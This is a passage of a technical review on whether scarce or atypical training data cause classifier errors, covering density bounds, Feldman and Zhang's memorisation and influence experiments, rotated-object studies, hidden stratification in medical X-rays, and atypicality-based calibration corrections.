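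A guarantee for a single input usually depends on an assumption about the correct rule. If the assumption is strong enough, the input need not be near any training sample. *Proofs as Explanations* (2025) studies such certificates. Suppose we know that the right label is "yes" above some threshold and "no" below it, and the training data contain a "no" at 3 and a "yes" at 7. Then the label at 100 must be "yes" even though no sample is nearby, but the label at 5 remains uncertain. In the paper's theory, the number of samples needed for a certificate depends on how close the input is to the boundary between the labels.

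The density bound shows that there is less evidence about sparse regions, but it gives no reason to expect more errors there. Whether errors are more common in those regions is an empirical question.

### Tests on small photographs

Ji and colleagues trained two standard image networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They repeated each combination with five random seeds. The networks correctly labelled 91% to 92% of CIFAR-10 test images and 70% to 73% of CIFAR-100 test images.

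For each network, they ranked the 10,000 test images by the logarithm of the bound and measured how well the ranking separated errors from correct decisions. In another test, they mixed in images from the other CIFAR set or from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and measured how well the same value detected the added images.

The weight between two patterns followed a bell curve in their Hamming distance. A narrow curve relies on the most relevant samples but leaves many regions with almost no density, and a wide one blurs the differences between regions. Ji and colleagues tried nine widths and 11 values of δ, and kept the pair that worked best on 7,500 validation images. They were using δ as a tuning parameter rather than a level of confidence, and in one run they chose 0.9, at which the bound would hold with a probability of only 10%.

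One of the eight competing methods was the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when several classes share it. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Training set | To be detected | Network | Density bound | Entropy | Best of nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | errors | VGG16 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-10 | errors | ResNet50 | 0.889 | 0.890 | 0.895 |
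| CIFAR-100 | errors | VGG16 | 0.864 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-100 | errors | ResNet50 | 0.827 | 0.859 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 images | VGG16 | 0.858 | 0.853 | 0.862 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 images | ResNet50 | 0.862 | 0.822 | 0.867 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | VGG16 | 0.886 | 0.869 | 0.886 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | ResNet50 | 0.915 | 0.858 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 images | VGG16 | 0.738 | 0.725 | 0.738 |
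| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 images | ResNet50 | 0.750 | 0.745 | 0.754 |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | VGG16 | 0.797 | 0.786 | 0.833 |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | ResNet50 | 0.807 | 0.814 | 0.814 |

Ji and colleagues summarise each method by its average shortfall from the best method in each setting. The density bound has the smallest shortfall overall, at −0.007, compared with −0.014 for entropy. Its advantage comes from foreign images, where its shortfall is −0.007 and entropy's is −0.025. On in-distribution errors, entropy is slightly better, at −0.002 compared with −0.006 for the density bound.

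The published averages for in-distribution errors match the CIFAR-10 results alone. If we include CIFAR-100, the shortfalls become about −0.003 for entropy and −0.011 for the density bound, mainly because the bound did badly with ResNet50. The density bound still has the best overall average, but there is little reason to prefer it to entropy for detecting ordinary errors.

Discarding the most suspect decisions improved accuracy. For CIFAR-100, the remaining decisions were about 90% accurate on average over all thresholds, compared with 70–73% when no decisions were discarded. But this average includes strict thresholds that discard most decisions. If a user kept 90% of the VGG16 network's decisions, even a perfect ranking could raise accuracy only from 70% to 78%.

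The density score also reflected how closely foreign images resembled the training classes. Ji and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, which consists of animals and vehicles, and used it to rank the classes of CIFAR-100 by suspicion. Mammals and vehicles tended to get lower suspicion scores than other classes. The correlation between suspicion and novelty was 0.51 for the density bound and 0.25 for entropy. This only partly helps a user who wants correct labels, because a fox that resembles the training dogs will get a low suspicion score even though its label is wrong.

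Ji and colleagues found that density in the last layer is associated with accuracy. They did not vary the number of training samples for any kind of image, so their results do not show that scarcity causes the errors.

### Newer bounds and density scores

Researchers have since obtained useful guarantees by using far fewer regions. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, divided 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs among 200 regions, an average of about 6,400 per region. Their bound is a network's training error plus a margin calculated from the number of samples in each region. For one large network with a training error of 3.5% and a test error of 20.3%, the bound was 30.0%, with at least 95% confidence. The bound was below 100% for all 30 networks they tested.

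This guarantee covers the average error over all inputs, so it could hold even if the network mislabelled every input in a sparse region. Than and Phan also require the regions to be independent of the trained network and its training data, which rules out the network's own activation regions.

*Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) gives a more local result for networks that predict numbers. In its bound on training error, the relevant sample size is the number k of samples in a neighbourhood, not the size n of the whole dataset. A larger neighbourhood reduces the effect of noise but makes it harder for one function to fit all the samples. Ji and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they chose the width of their weighting curve.

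Other recent work uses density only as a score. Ji and colleagues count training samples of all classes together, so an image labelled "cat" can get a high density from nearby dogs. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) instead estimates a separate density for each class in the penultimate layer, using the distance to the k-th nearest sample in that class, where k is a fixed fraction of the class size. At 1%, for example, k would be 50 for a class of 5,000 and 5 for a class of 500. This makes densities comparable between classes of different sizes, but a rare class does not get a low density merely for being rare.

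The result also depends on which representation of the images is used to measure density. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) used networks separate from the classifier to turn ImageNet photographs into lists of numbers called embeddings. They accepted a classifier's decision only if enough training images lay within a set distance of the new image. One classifier had an accuracy of 69.6% on the test images. With the best embedding, the accuracy of its accepted decisions rose to about 83%, averaged over acceptance rates from 10% to 100%. The filter achieved 45% of the largest possible gain with that embedding and 19% with the weakest. The network behind the best embedding was trained on 142 million images, so its success does not show that the classifier's own activations contain the same information.

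For four of the six embeddings, the distance to the nearest training image worked better than using any larger number of neighbors. This fits Feldman's argument that one sample can be enough, but Kazanskii and Kasianov did not test how a decision changes when that image is left out of training.

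## Experiments that remove or add rare training samples

An experimenter can measure the effect of scarcity separately from that of difficulty by removing or adding training samples of one kind and retraining the network.

### Making one digit rare

Researchers at the University of York ran a simple version of this experiment to accompany the paper by Paterson and colleagues. They trained a network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, to output only whether a digit was odd or even, so each label covered five known subclasses. The network had one hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons.

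The researchers picked one digit and discarded each of its samples with a probability of 0.8, so that about a fifth remained. They trained the network on the reduced data, measured its error rate on every digit, and did this 30 times for each of the ten digits. Every digit had a higher error rate when it was rare. The network was 1.6 times as likely to mislabel zero, the smallest increase, and 5.1 times as likely to mislabel nine, the largest.

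The York page describes a reduction from 10,000 samples to about 2,000, which cannot be right because MNIST has only about 6,000 training images per digit. Discarding four fifths of them would leave about 1,200. The error doesn't affect the ratios, but it does change how many samples count as "rare".

A digit with 1,200 samples is still far from a singleton, so in Feldman's basic model it would have no more errors than a group with 6,000. The York result probably occurs because each digit contains many smaller groups, such as different ways of writing a nine, and removing samples of the digit leaves some of these groups with few or none. Zero may be affected least because no odd digit looks much like it, whereas a nine can easily resemble a four, which has the opposite label.

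Discarding most of the fours also lowers the share of even digits in the training data from about 50% to 46%, which makes "odd" a somewhat better guess for any doubtful image. This shift is probably too small to explain a fivefold increase. The ratios don't show how large the error rates are. If a network mislabels 1% of nines when they are common, a ratio of 5.1 means it still labels about 95% of them correctly when they are rare.

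Paterson and colleagues instead added 1,000 copies of triangular fours to the digits and extra white cats to a set of pet photographs. They report that their method improved performance on the rare subclasses and overall.

### Measuring the effect of a single training image

Feldman's theory predicts more specifically that a single training sample can determine how a network labels other samples from the same group. Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

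The experiment required estimates of Feldman's memorisation value for each training image and of the influence value, which is how much a training image's presence raises the chance that the network labels a given test image correctly. Training many networks with and without each image would be the obvious way to estimate both, but for 50,000 images this would take millions of training runs.

Feldman and Zhang instead trained every network on a random 70% of the training images. Any given image is then present for about 70% of the networks and absent for the rest, so the same networks can be used to study every image:

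memorisation of i = share of networks trained with i that label i correctly − share of networks trained without i that label i correctly

influence of i on j = share of networks trained with i that label j correctly − share of networks trained without i that label j correctly

The experiments used 4,000 networks for MNIST, 4,000 for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. Of 4,000 networks, about 2,800 were trained on a given image and 1,200 were not. If 90% of the 2,800 and 55% of the 1,200 label a test image correctly, the training image's influence on that test image is 0.35. The standard error of an estimate like this is below 0.02.

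Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class. They kept a pair if the training image had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and its influence on the test image was at least 0.15. With millions of possible pairs, some will pass only because chance has raised their estimates. To check this, they made the selection twice for CIFAR-100, using 2,000 networks each time. They found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each set were also in the other.

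| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one high-influence training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

In CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nearly nine in ten of the affected test images had only one high-influence training image. Feldman and Zhang consider this strong support for the long-tail theory, in which singletons play a central role. MNIST has few high-influence pairs of training and test images, as expected, since its images vary much less and each class has thousands of samples.

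However, the method is much better at finding dependence on one image than on several. Suppose a network labels a test image correctly if it has trained on at least one of two similar images, and incorrectly otherwise. Leaving out one of the two matters only when the other is also missing, which happens 30% of the time, so each has an influence of 0.3. With three similar images, the influence of each is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, below the threshold. We can therefore learn little from the counts about how many test images depend on small groups of training images.

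Most memorised images did not strongly affect any test image. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had a memorisation value above 0.25, but at most 1,015 of these belonged to a high-influence pair. Feldman and Zhang found atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled pictures among the images with values near 1. Some of the atypical pictures may help with inputs that the test set happens to lack. If a group makes up one input in 50,000, a test set of 10,000 images has only an 18% chance of containing any member of it.

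Feldman and Zhang repeated the CIFAR-100 estimates with three other architectures and found largely the same memorised images and high-influence pairs. The results differed more between networks whose accuracy differed more. Dependence on particular images therefore comes mostly from the data rather than the network's design.

### Removing the influential images

To measure the combined effect of these images, Feldman and Zhang removed every CIFAR-100 training image that belonged to a high-influence pair. They compared the accuracy of networks trained with and without these images, averaged over 100 runs. The row for the other test images can be calculated from the other two rows.

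| Test images | Accuracy with all training images | Accuracy without the influential images | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 888 affected images | 72.14% | 45.38% | −26.76 |
| 9,112 other images | 76.4% | 76.3% | −0.2 |
| All 10,000 images | 76.06% | 73.52% | −2.54 |

The roughly 1,000 influential images that were removed made up at most 2% of the training set. Networks trained on a random 70% of the images had an accuracy of 72.3%, so removing 15,000 random images lowered accuracy only about one and a half times as much as removing the influential ones. Nearly all of the drop from removing the influential images occurred on the affected test images, as we would expect if each influential image mainly helps with others like it.

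In Feldman's simplest examples, a classifier trained without the influential images would have to guess among 100 classes, so it would label 1% of the affected images correctly. With the influential images, it would label 100% correctly. The real networks labelled 45% correctly without the influential images, so they must have learned to label many of the affected images from other training images. With the influential images, they still mislabelled 28%.

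The drop from 72% to 45% also overstates how much rare images in general depend on single samples. Feldman and Zhang chose the 888 test images because earlier networks had depended on particular training images to classify them, so a large drop is unsurprising. The overall drop of 2.54 points has a similar problem, because the researchers chose which training images to remove by their effect on this test set. Many of those images would have no close counterpart in a new test set.

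Near-duplicates are another complication, because a network that memorises one of two almost identical photographs will do well on the other without having learned much about a rare kind of object. Feldman and Zhang found that influences above 0.4 almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar-looking images from different series.

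Later work confirms that duplicates explain part of the benefit of memorisation. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Becker, Konrad and colleagues suppressed memorisation in networks trained on CIFAR-100, which lowered test accuracy. Accuracy fell less on ciFAIR-100, a version in which other researchers had replaced the duplicated test images with new ones.

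Removing all memorised images, instead of only the influential ones, discards harmful images as well as useful ones. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, perhaps because removing mislabelled images helps the network and offsets some of the harm from losing the atypical ones.

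*Captured by Captions* (2025) reports results that fit this explanation. It studies CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, and measures the accuracy of a simple classifier that takes the network's internal values as inputs. Removing memorised samples changed this accuracy more than removing random ones did. Accuracy improved at first, when the removed samples were mislabelled, and then dropped sharply when they were atypical. A high memorisation score is therefore not enough to decide whether a sample should stay in the training set.

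### Memorised images in the penultimate layer

Training thousands of networks takes a lot of computation, so Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100 and recorded its penultimate-layer values for every image. They then trained 4,000 new output layers on these values, each with a random 70% of the training images, which made training 720 times faster. If networks memorise labels mainly in the output layer, the estimates from these layers should have been similar to those from the full networks.

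When just the output layer was retrained, only 38 training images had a memorisation value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the whole network was trained afresh each time. The new output layers were 75.8% accurate on test images, almost as accurate as the original network (75.9%), although each had trained on 30% fewer images. The layers below had already trained on the images left out of each output layer's training.

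Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation happens before the output layer. At the penultimate layer, an atypical image's values are already close to those of other images in its class, so an output layer can label it correctly without having trained on it. The shortcut still found 457 pairs with an influence of at least 0.15, but in most pairs the images did not look alike.

This is a problem for monitors that use the penultimate layer to detect rare inputs. If training has moved the values of an unusual lobster close to those of ordinary lobsters, a new lobster of the same unusual kind may also get ordinary values. The monitor would then not flag it, even though the decision depended on a single training image.

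The experiment shows only that the memorised images' values fall on the correct side of the boundaries between classes. It does not show that these images have ordinary activation patterns, because Feldman and Zhang did not compare which neurons were on and off. Two inputs can get the same label from entirely different sets of active neurons, as in the cat-and-dog example with photographs A and B.

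Becker and colleagues found that the penultimate layer retains much information about individual images. They gave every ImageNet training image one of 100,000 random labels in addition to its real one, and attached a second output layer to the network to predict the random labels from the penultimate values. In this default set-up, the second layer did not affect the rest of the network. By the end of training, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. Because the labels were unrelated to what the images show, it could do this only by telling training images apart.

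The penultimate values can therefore be similar enough within a class to produce the right label and still differ enough to identify individual images. Common images can be just as identifiable as rare ones, so this doesn't make rare images easy to detect. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of an image's random label had almost no correlation with its memorisation value as Feldman and Zhang define it (r = 0.08). Becker and colleagues argue that Feldman and Zhang's value measures how unique an image is, since two similar images can both be memorised without either being necessary. Uniqueness is more relevant to whether a decision depends on one training sample.

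### Suppressing memorisation in small classes

Becker and colleagues also used the second output layer to discourage memorisation. They added a penalty that grew when the random labels became easy to predict, and trained the layers below to reduce it. They did not apply the penalty to the real output layer. With this method, they could keep all the training images and change only how much the network could learn about each one.

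On the full ImageNet set, the best setting of the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images, test accuracy fell. The researchers suspected that dataset size was responsible, so they trained networks on smaller parts of ImageNet. The penalty improved accuracy only when they used a large part of the dataset. When they added wrong labels to ImageNet, the penalty helped substantially, because fitting a wrong label never helps with new images.

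Their most direct test of rare classes used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which the number of training images varies widely between classes and the test set is unchanged. When they suppressed memorisation, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while larger classes sometimes did better than without suppression. This agrees with Feldman's prediction that limiting memorisation disproportionately harms rare groups.

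This result may have another cause. Recognising an image's class narrows down its random label, and much more so when the class is small. If a class has ten training images, a network that recognises the class can guess the random label correctly at least one time in ten, even if it cannot tell the ten images apart. With 1,000 images, this falls to about one in 1,000. The penalty may therefore have discouraged the network from recognising small classes as well as from memorising their images. The penalty in this test was also ten times as strong as the setting that worked best on the full dataset. The figure of 80 should not be taken as a general minimum for learning a class.

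When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty only to the last layer of an ImageNet network, the random labels became harder to predict from that layer but easier to predict from several earlier layers. A network may therefore retain sample-specific information that a monitor of the last hidden layer would miss.

### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Other experiments keep the object the same and change the viewing angle. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used three-dimensional computer models of objects that networks recognised easily in their usual poses. The networks mislabelled the objects in 97% of possible poses. An object in an unusual pose, such as an upside-down fire engine, is a natural example of a rare subclass.

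In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) repeated the test with 38 newer networks. They created 27,540 images of 17 objects, rotating each object around one axis at a time and placing it in front of different backgrounds. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 percentage points compared with nearly upright views of the same objects, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points.

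Networks that had trained on more images generally had smaller drops. The best network, however, had trained on only 300 million images and outperformed networks trained on 3.6 billion, perhaps partly because its training included artificially rotated images. With this training, it was robust when the whole picture turned but less robust when the object turned in three dimensions. Artificial samples helped mostly with the kind of variation they contained.

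Computer-generated poses probably exaggerate the problem for everyday photographs. Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on images that people had taken while walking around real objects. The networks scored an average of 5.2 points lower on these images than on a set of mostly ordinary views, and four networks trained on very large datasets did almost equally well on both sets.

Some unusual views are hard for people too. Abbas and Deny mention that people would confuse a hammerhead shark with other sharks if its head were not visible. A follow-up study, *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), therefore tested people and networks on the same images. It used 51 objects and asked for a choice between two labels, so guessing would be right half the time.

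| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People with unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People who saw the image for 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Average of five image networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People with enough time made almost no mistakes on the rotated images, so the images contained enough information for a correct answer. But Ollikka and colleagues had chosen nearly half of the rotated images because another network, EfficientNet, mislabelled them, which biased the test against networks. On those images the five networks were right 54.2% of the time. On rotated images that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, they were right 80.0% of the time, which was still well below people's accuracy.

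Gemini's result shows that models do not inevitably fail on unusual poses. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that Gemini may use the two possible answers to reinterpret the image, as people can, or that its training data may have been different. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct, because it changed the test images and not the training data.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested newer systems on the related task of judging whether one image was a rotated version of another. For printed letters, GPT-5.2 recognised 53% of the true rotations and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 79%. For characters from 50 handwritten scripts, the figures were 70% and 55%. The systems usually answered "no" correctly when the characters were different, so the errors came largely from a tendency to answer "no". These results do not contradict Gemini's earlier success, because recognising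 a rotation is a different task from naming a rotated object.

### Withholding a pose from training

In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) tested whether missing samples cause such failures by controlling which poses a network saw in training. They rotated every MNIST digit to eight angles, 45° apart. They trained on all eight angles for nine of the digits but left out the upright position for the tenth. They repeated this with each digit in turn and with three kinds of network.

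The networks did well on new images of the poses they had trained on but much worse on the missing upright digit. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help. They failed because the training data lacked this combination of digit and angle, even though an upright five is an ordinary, easy image and the networks had learned from other digits that rotation does not change the label.

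Accuracy improved when Perin and Deny used more rotation angles, with smaller steps between them. In their theory, which treats networks as infinitely wide, success requires the classes to be sufficiently distinct and neighbouring rotations to be sufficiently close. The network can fill a small gap between similar images of the same digit, but it does not learn a general rule about rotation that it can apply across a large gap.

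Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, found somewhat more transfer from one object to another. They trained networks to tell apart 50 objects, such as different models of airplane, with 4,000 images of each. The training images showed some objects from all directions and the others only from a narrow range. They varied the number of fully shown objects from 10 to 40 but kept the total at 200,000 images.

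As the number of fully seen objects increased, the networks became better at recognising the other objects in orientations they had never seen those objects in. The improvement was mostly for rotations within the plane of the picture, which turn the image without revealing a new side of the object. Cooper and colleagues counted a network as able to generalise to an orientation even if it did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right 2% of the time.

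*When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) similarly reports that training on more combinations of object category and viewpoint improved accuracy on unseen combinations, even though the total number of images stayed the same. This also lowered accuracy on the combinations seen in training, which had fewer images each.

In both studies, the training data never included samples of the exact input being tested, yet accuracy changed. A count of similar training samples is therefore an incomplete guide to reliability, because the network may have learned from other objects how to classify the input.

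Cooper and colleagues also examined the penultimate layer. For each strongly active neuron, they compared its average value a for an object in familiar orientations with its average value b in other orientations:

invariance = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

A neuron with averages of 0.8 and 0.6 has an invariance of 0.86, while one with averages of 0.8 and 0.2 has an invariance of 0.4. For objects that appeared in training only in a narrow range of orientations, accuracy tended to be higher when invariance was higher. The networks also tended to label new orientations correctly when those orientations produced familiar neuron values.

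This relationship disappeared for fully seen objects. The neuron values again changed more for some orientations than for others, but accuracy was close to 100% for all of them. The networks had learned to give the same label to different sets of values. An input is therefore not necessarily at risk of misclassification just because its activations differ from the most common ones in its class. The risk seems to depend on whether the network has trained on inputs with similar activations, which is what an activation monitor is designed to check.

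### Separating scarcity from difficulty

Suppose a network mislabels 20% of a rare subclass and 5% of a common one. To measure how much of the 15-point difference is due to scarcity, developers can collect enough samples to make the two subclasses equally common, then retrain the network. If the rare subclass's error rate drops to 12%, scarcity accounted for 8 of the 15 points. The other 7 have other causes, such as blurred images or a close resemblance to another class. If the error rate stays at 20%, scarcity did not cause the difference.

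Only an experiment that changes the training data can separate these effects. Someone who wants to choose decisions for rechecking may not need to separate them, because a reliable correlation between rarity and error is useful whatever its cause. But the correlation may not hold when the inputs change. A monitor might work well in one hospital because rare cases there also tend to have poor scans, but be much less useful in a hospital with better equipment. If scarcity itself causes the errors, the correlation should carry over to other hospitals more reliably, as long as the network and its training data stay the same.

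The size of that effect remains uncertain for most kinds of input. The York researchers compared only two levels of scarcity for each digit, and the classes in ImageNet-LT differ in difficulty as well as size. A more informative experiment would train networks with one, ten, 100 and 1,000 samples of the same subclass and record the error rate and activation patterns at each step. This would show whether errors and unfamiliar patterns become less common together or one persists after the other has gone.

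## Error rates on uncommon inputs in natural datasets and deployed systems

Observational studies compare error rates on common and uncommon inputs as they occur in hospitals, on the web or on the road, without altering the training data. They cover far more kinds of input than experiments that do alter it, but they make it harder to separate the effect of scarcity from the effects of difficulty, poor image quality and wrong labels.

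### Hidden subclasses in X-rays

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for a label that covers unrecorded subclasses on which a network may do much worse than average. They looked for such subclasses in three ways:

- In schema completion, a specialist decides in advance which subclasses matter and labels the test samples accordingly.
- In error auditing, a specialist looks through the network's mistakes for a recognisable pattern.
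- In algorithmic measurement, a program groups similar test samples, and a person examines the groups with high error rates.

The first approach misses any subclass the specialist did not think of, and the second can miss a subclass with too few errors to form a pattern.

Schema completion produced the result on subtle hip fractures. The same radiologist also sorted the fractures by their position on the thigh bone.

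| Fractures | Cases | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 98.1% |
| Pertrochanteric | 319 | 99.7% |
| Subcapital | 169 | 98.7% |
| Cervical (through the neck of the bone) | 81 | 91.1% |
| Subtrochanteric | 29 | 95.7% |
| Subtle, in any position | 38 | 90.0% |

The two most common positions have the highest detection rates, as we would expect if scarcity matters. But the network detected a larger share of subtrochanteric fractures than of cervical ones, which were almost three times as common. This may be chance, since there were only 29 cases. Subtle fractures are both rare and, by definition, hard to see, so either could explain their low detection rate. The counts describe the cases the radiologist labelled, so they indicate training frequency only if the training set had a similar mix.

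A radiologist auditing a network's errors on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays found a larger gap. Many of the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) cases that the network missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. The network distinguished these from X-rays without pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.94, but the AUROC for cases without drains was 0.77. This difference was not visible in the overall AUROC of 0.87. Patients without drains most need a diagnosis because nobody has treated them yet.

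The network had probably learned to use the drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. If so, the number of training images without drains is only part of the problem. Developers could weaken the shortcut without adding untreated cases by including X-rays of patients who have a drain but no longer have a collapsed lung.

Wrong labels are another possible cause. In the limb X-rays, the original labels marked 92% of the images with fractures as abnormal and 85% of those with metal hardware, but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. The network was therefore trained to call the other 40% of joint disease images normal, which helps explain why it did worst on joint disease even though this was the most common of the three. Wrong labels in a test set also distort the measured error rate. With the same labels, a network that correctly called every joint disease image abnormal would appear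 to be wrong on 40% of them. If a rare subclass had equally poor labels, its high error rate would look like strong evidence that rarity causes errors.

For algorithmic measurement, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped test images of the same label by the network's internal values just before the softmax, then compared a group with a high error rate to one with a low error rate. For pneumothorax, images with drains made up 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so the internal values clearly reflected the hidden subclass. The values barely reflected the subclasses in the limb X-rays, where images with hardware made up 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error group, and images with joint disease made up 12% and 8%. A program that relies on internal values can therefore miss a subclass on which the network does badly.

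### Measuring how atypical an input is

Naming subclasses takes a specialist's time. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, instead gave every input a number for how poorly the training data represent it:

atypicality(x) = −max over classes y of log P(x | y)

Here P(x | y) is the density of inputs like x within class y. The formula uses the class in which x is least unusual, so an input is atypical only if it is unusual in every class. To estimate the density, the researchers fitted a bell curve to each class's training values in the penultimate layer, giving each curve its own centre but the same shape as the others.

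Suppose the layer had a single neuron whose value averaged 2 for cats and 6 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 for both.

| Neuron value | Distance from the nearest class average | Atypicality |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 4 | 8.9 |

An input of 4 lies midway between the classes, so the network's confidence should be low. An input of 10 lies far on the dog side. A classifier with its boundary midway between the classes would call it a dog with high confidence, although hardly any training dog had a value near 10. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that confidence alone cannot distinguish this case from an ordinary dog.

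A second measure, class atypicality, is defined as −log P(y), where P(y) is the class's share of the training data. A class with 1% of the samples has a value of 4.6, and a class with 0.01% has a value of 9.2. Input atypicality does not depend on the number of samples in a class, so a member of a tiny class can have low input atypicality if it is close to the centre of that class.

The researchers then used the expected calibration error to measure how well confidence matched accuracy. They sorted decisions into ten ranges of confidence, found the gap between confidence and accuracy in each range, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to ranges with more decisions. For instance, if a network is 90% confident in each of 100 decisions and 80 are right, the error is 10 percentage points. The table gives this error for networks trained on equally many samples of each class, with test images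 divided into fifths by atypicality.

| Test images | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical fifth | 2.9 points | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |
| Second fifth | 3.9 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Third fifth | 5.0 | 0.4 | 10.1 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.2 | 0.9 | 25.7 |
| Most atypical fifth | 8.4 | 14.2 | 37.1 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that confidence was least accurate on the most atypical images in all three datasets, although in CIFAR-10 nearly all of the inaccuracy was in the most atypical fifth. Classification accuracy also fell as atypicality rose. Among decisions in the same confidence range, those on atypical inputs were wrong more often, which suggests that internal values contain information about errors that confidence lacks. But the atypicality measure uses the sizes of the neuron values, so the result may not hold for records of only whether each neuron was on or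 off.

The result also doesn't show that scarcity caused the errors, because blurred or mislabelled images may count as atypical too. All the classes in these three datasets were equally common in training, so class size cannot explain the trend. But the study did not count how many similar training images each test image had.

A theorem in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect. It covers logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on data that form a single bell-shaped cloud. The labels follow the same rule everywhere and are, if anything, less random far from the centre than near it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues prove that the fitted classifier is still overconfident, that its overconfidence grows with distance from the centre, and that the gap widens with fewer training samples. Small errors in the fitted weights have larger effects on distant inputs. At least in this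 model, which assumes among other things a weak relationship between inputs and labels, atypicality can therefore cause overconfidence without blur or wrong labels.

The researchers found similar trends for text. They used Alpaca-7B, an early open language model, and called a prompt atypical if the model assigned it a low probability. On film reviews, the model classified sentiment correctly for 88.7% of the most typical quarter and 75.6% of the least typical quarter. Some of this drop may come from length, because each extra word generally lowers a text's probability.

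### Correcting for rare classes

The drops were largest for rare classes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with unequal class sizes, into fifths by frequency.

| Classes | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy after correction | Calibration error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common fifth | 71.6% | 1.9 points | 62.7% | 1.3 points |
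| Second fifth | 59.2% | 3.2 | 57.6% | 2.2 |
| Third fifth | 48.1% | 8.1 | 52.5% | 2.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 30.9% | 17.1 | 44.6% | 3.2 |
| Rarest fifth | 11.3% | 32.4 | 31.8% | 8.2 |

On the rarest classes, the network was right 11% of the time but about 44% confident on average. Many of the images that it mislabelled were evidently not beyond recognition, because a correction to the output alone nearly tripled accuracy on these classes. The correction has the form:

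log corrected probability of class y = φ × log original probability + S_y + constant

The factor φ depends on the input's atypicality. Values below 1 bring the probabilities closer together, so with φ = 0.5 and S_y equal for both classes, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. The term S_y raises or lowers a class's probability regardless of the input. If a network gives a common class 60% and a rare one 40%, adding 1 to the rare class's S_y (with φ = 1) raises that class's probability to 64% and changes the predicted label. The researchers fitted φ and S_y on labelled samples held back from training, and rare classes received the largest additions.

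Averaged over the five groups of classes, the correction raised accuracy from 44.2% to 49.8%. But it lowered accuracy on the most common classes by 8.9 points, and the overall gain depends on the test set having the same number of images per class. If 80% of inputs in deployment came from the most common group and the rest were spread evenly over the others, the correction would lower accuracy from about 65% to 59%. Developers would need to fit the correction on samples with the mix of classes they expect in use.

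As in the experiments by Fang and colleagues, some of the original errors on rare classes occur because the classifier has a reasonable bias toward common labels, not because it failed to learn what the rare classes look like.

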